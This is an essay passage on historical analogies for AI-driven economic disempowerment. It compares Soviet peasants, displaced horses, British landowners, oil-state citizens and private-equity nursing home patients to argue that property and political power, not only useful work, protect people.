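The Soviet Union tried to grow by reinvesting as much as it could. In the early 1930s the government took grain from peasants to feed industrial workers and pay for foreign machinery, and millions of people starved. The state let peasants die even though it needed their labour. Kulveit and colleagues are right that an economy's need for workers can protect them, but this protection is weak against a government that can use force.

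The strategy did produce fast growth for a while. According to *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, labour productivity grew by 3 percent a year in the 1930s and 6 percent in the 1950s. Growth then faded, even though the Soviet Union continued to invest one of the highest shares of output in the world until the 1980s. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after adjusting for investment and education.

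Their explanation is that Soviet industry could not easily replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when a second lathe adds little without a second operator. The table shows how much output rises each time capital per worker doubles, using a standard formula in which capital initially earns a third of income.

| Doubling of capital per worker | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.4 |
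|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 18% |
| Second | 26% | 7% |
| Third | 26% | 3% |

With the lower elasticity, a country can keep sacrificing consumption to build factories and gain almost no extra output. Japan and South Korea relied on capital just as heavily but got more output from it.

The statistics behind this explanation are shaky. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error that substantially changed the results. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the correction but said a modified model still pointed to the same cause. *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* gives a different account, in which growth in output from a given amount of labour and capital slowed from 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s to below zero in the 1980s.

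If Soviet growth slowed because there were too few workers for the machines, AI that could do the work would remove the problem. If it slowed because planners built the wrong things, AI might plan better, but it could also repeat the mistake on a larger scale. An economy that saves more than its rivals will outgrow them only if it also invests reasonably well. For example, an economy that reinvests 40 percent of its net output at a 5 percent return grows by 2 percent a year, while one that reinvests 20 percent at a 15 percent return grows by 3 percent and has a larger share of its output left to consume.

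### Working horses

In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might displace workers as they had displaced horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

Horse numbers rose during the age of steam railways, because trains brought more goods to stations and horses had to haul them to shops and farms. Like the hand weavers, horses benefited from a machine that did a related task. The decline came later, when tractors and lorries took over the hauling and ploughing.

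After that, a horse's work was often worth less than its feed. If a horse eats 60 cents of feed a day and tractors lower the value of its daily work from $1 to 50 cents, its owner loses 10 cents a day by keeping it.

The comparison between horses and people fails in several ways. Horses owned nothing, so they received no income from the tractors that replaced them. They also could not vote for public support or train for other work. Their owners controlled breeding, so they could let the population shrink without killing every horse they no longer needed. A person with savings and a vote is in a much stronger position than a horse was, while someone with neither is closer to the horse's position, though other people may still care what happens to her.

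Several million horses live in the United States today, mostly because people enjoy riding them. They may well have easier lives than cart horses did, but their numbers and treatment depend on what their owners like.

### Landowners who missed the new wealth

English aristocrats, unlike horses, had property and political power. Duvenaud says in his interview with Wiblin that, as far as he understands, they still became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

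The figures support only part of this. In Crafts's estimates, the share of British income that went to land rent fell from 21.8 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860. But his growth rates imply that the economy became about 4.6 times as large over the same period, so total rent rose by nearly 80 percent. This is relative disempowerment, but landowners as a class did not become poorer during those 90 years. Duvenaud may be right about what came next, because rents slumped towards the end of the century as railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain.

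Crafts argues that profits rose at the expense of landowners rather than workers. Landowners' wealth was in land, which has a fixed supply, and they saved a smaller share of their income than factory owners did. People today who hold most of their savings in a house are in a similar position.

The landowners also used their power to slow the change. Parliament kept out cheap foreign grain until 1846, which kept rents and bread prices high. Even after Parliament let the grain in, the law continued to protect their land. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to live on property in an AI-run economy. But the factory owners who overtook the aristocracy had reasons to leave the old owners alone that machines would not have. They often wanted country houses and titled sons-in-law, and they relied on the same courts.

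### Governments that live on oil

Duvenaud believes that Western governments have treated people well because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin. Oil states offer a partial test, since a government that gets its money from a few wells needs taxpayers less.

Equatorial Guinea has had the same president since 1979. Offshore oil made its income per head one of the highest in Africa, yet much of the population remained poor. In Kuwait and Qatar, by contrast, citizens receive free health care and well-paid government jobs, although they have little say in how the country is run. Foreign workers get far less, even though they do most of the work and the economy depends on their labour rather than the citizens'.

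How generous a government can be depends partly on its revenue per citizen. A government with $50,000 of oil revenue per citizen can give each one $10,000 and keep four-fifths for itself. If it had $1,000 per citizen, the same share would give each one $200. An automated economy could be rich enough for even a selfish ruler to keep everyone comfortable, but people without political power would have no way to object if the payments stopped.

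Norway shows that citizens can keep control of oil wealth. It was already a democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil in 1969. The state puts its oil revenue into a publicly owned fund, and voters can remove a government that misuses it. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its own oil fund.

Political scientists disagree about which pattern is typical. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and argued in 2011 that oil had not made them more authoritarian, and that many would have been badly governed even without it. No oil state is a full test of Duvenaud's claim, because they all still need people to run hospitals, build roads and serve as soldiers or police.

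### Nursing homes under private equity

Growth can also bypass customers. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within a few years, so they have an unusually strong reason to raise profits quickly. NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* reports that private equity's share of US nursing facilities rose from under 1 percent in 2005 to 9 percent in 2015.

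Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, compared patient outcomes at 1,674 nursing homes before and after private equity firms bought them, using other for-profit homes to account for general trends. The data covered 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Roughly one patient in six died during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

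In a simple comparison, deaths rose by about 2 percent after a private equity firm bought a nursing home. But the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide any harm. People tend to choose a home nearby, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with a patient's health. Gupta and colleagues could therefore compare similar patients who ended up under different owners because of where they lived. With this method, the increase was 11 percent, or about 2 additional deaths for every 100 patients, which comes to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

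Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient after a purchase. Bills rose by 8 percent, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. In one of the largest such deals, the Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the buildings for $6.1 billion. The chain then had to rent them back, and it went bankrupt in 2018.

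The size of the effect is disputable. The 11 percent figure comes mainly from patients who choose a home because it is close, and they may be worse at judging quality than those who shop around. Some patients did slightly better under private equity. A 3 percent cut in assistants' hours seems a small cause for so many deaths, though inspectors' ratings also fell. Earlier research on five Ohio chains found little sign of worse care, but it did not examine deaths. Another study found that after purchases, staffing improved at homes facing strong competition and worsened at the others.

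The estimate has changed little. An early version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the increase at 10 percent, and Gupta and colleagues kept the 11 percent figure when they published in a finance journal in 2024. The study compares private equity with other for-profit owners, so it measures the effect of a stronger profit motive rather than of profit as such.

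Nursing homes are an extreme market because the government pays about three-quarters of the bill at fixed rates and patients rarely respond to published ratings, so a home loses little by giving worse care. Private equity has improved products and workplace safety in industries where customers can judge what they buy. The hollow economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* would be more like nursing homes, because its buyers could not check what AI had done for them.

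### Labour, ownership and power

The table compares six of these groups by whether the economy needed their work, what they owned and how much political power they had.

| Group | Needed as workers | Owned | Political power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand weavers, 1806–1820 | Less and less | Little | Little | Real income more than halved |
| British workers, 1840–1900 | Yes | Little | Growing | Real wages more than doubled |
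| Soviet peasants, early 1930s | Yes | Almost nothing | None | Millions starved |
| British landowners, 1770–1860 | No | Land | Great, later less | Richer, with a smaller share |
| Norwegians since 1969 | Not for oil revenue | A public oil fund | Equal votes | Broadly shared wealth |
| US horses, 1915–1960 | Less and less | Nothing | None | Numbers fell by almost 90% |

Soviet peasants suffered even though their work was needed. The landowners and Norwegians did well from wealth that did not depend on their work. No group that lacked both property and political power did well. Six hand-picked cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that neither fast growth nor useful work is enough on its own to protect people.

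Acemoglu and Johnson stress bargaining power, which for workers has usually meant the ability to strike. A strike hurts an employer only if he needs the strikers, so AI would weaken this form of power first. Votes and property can outlast the power to strike if the state keeps honouring them.

People may also find it much easier to secure those rights before they need them. Norwegians had theirs before Norway found oil, while the weavers asked for theirs after their incomes had collapsed, when fewer than one British man in ten could vote. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force.
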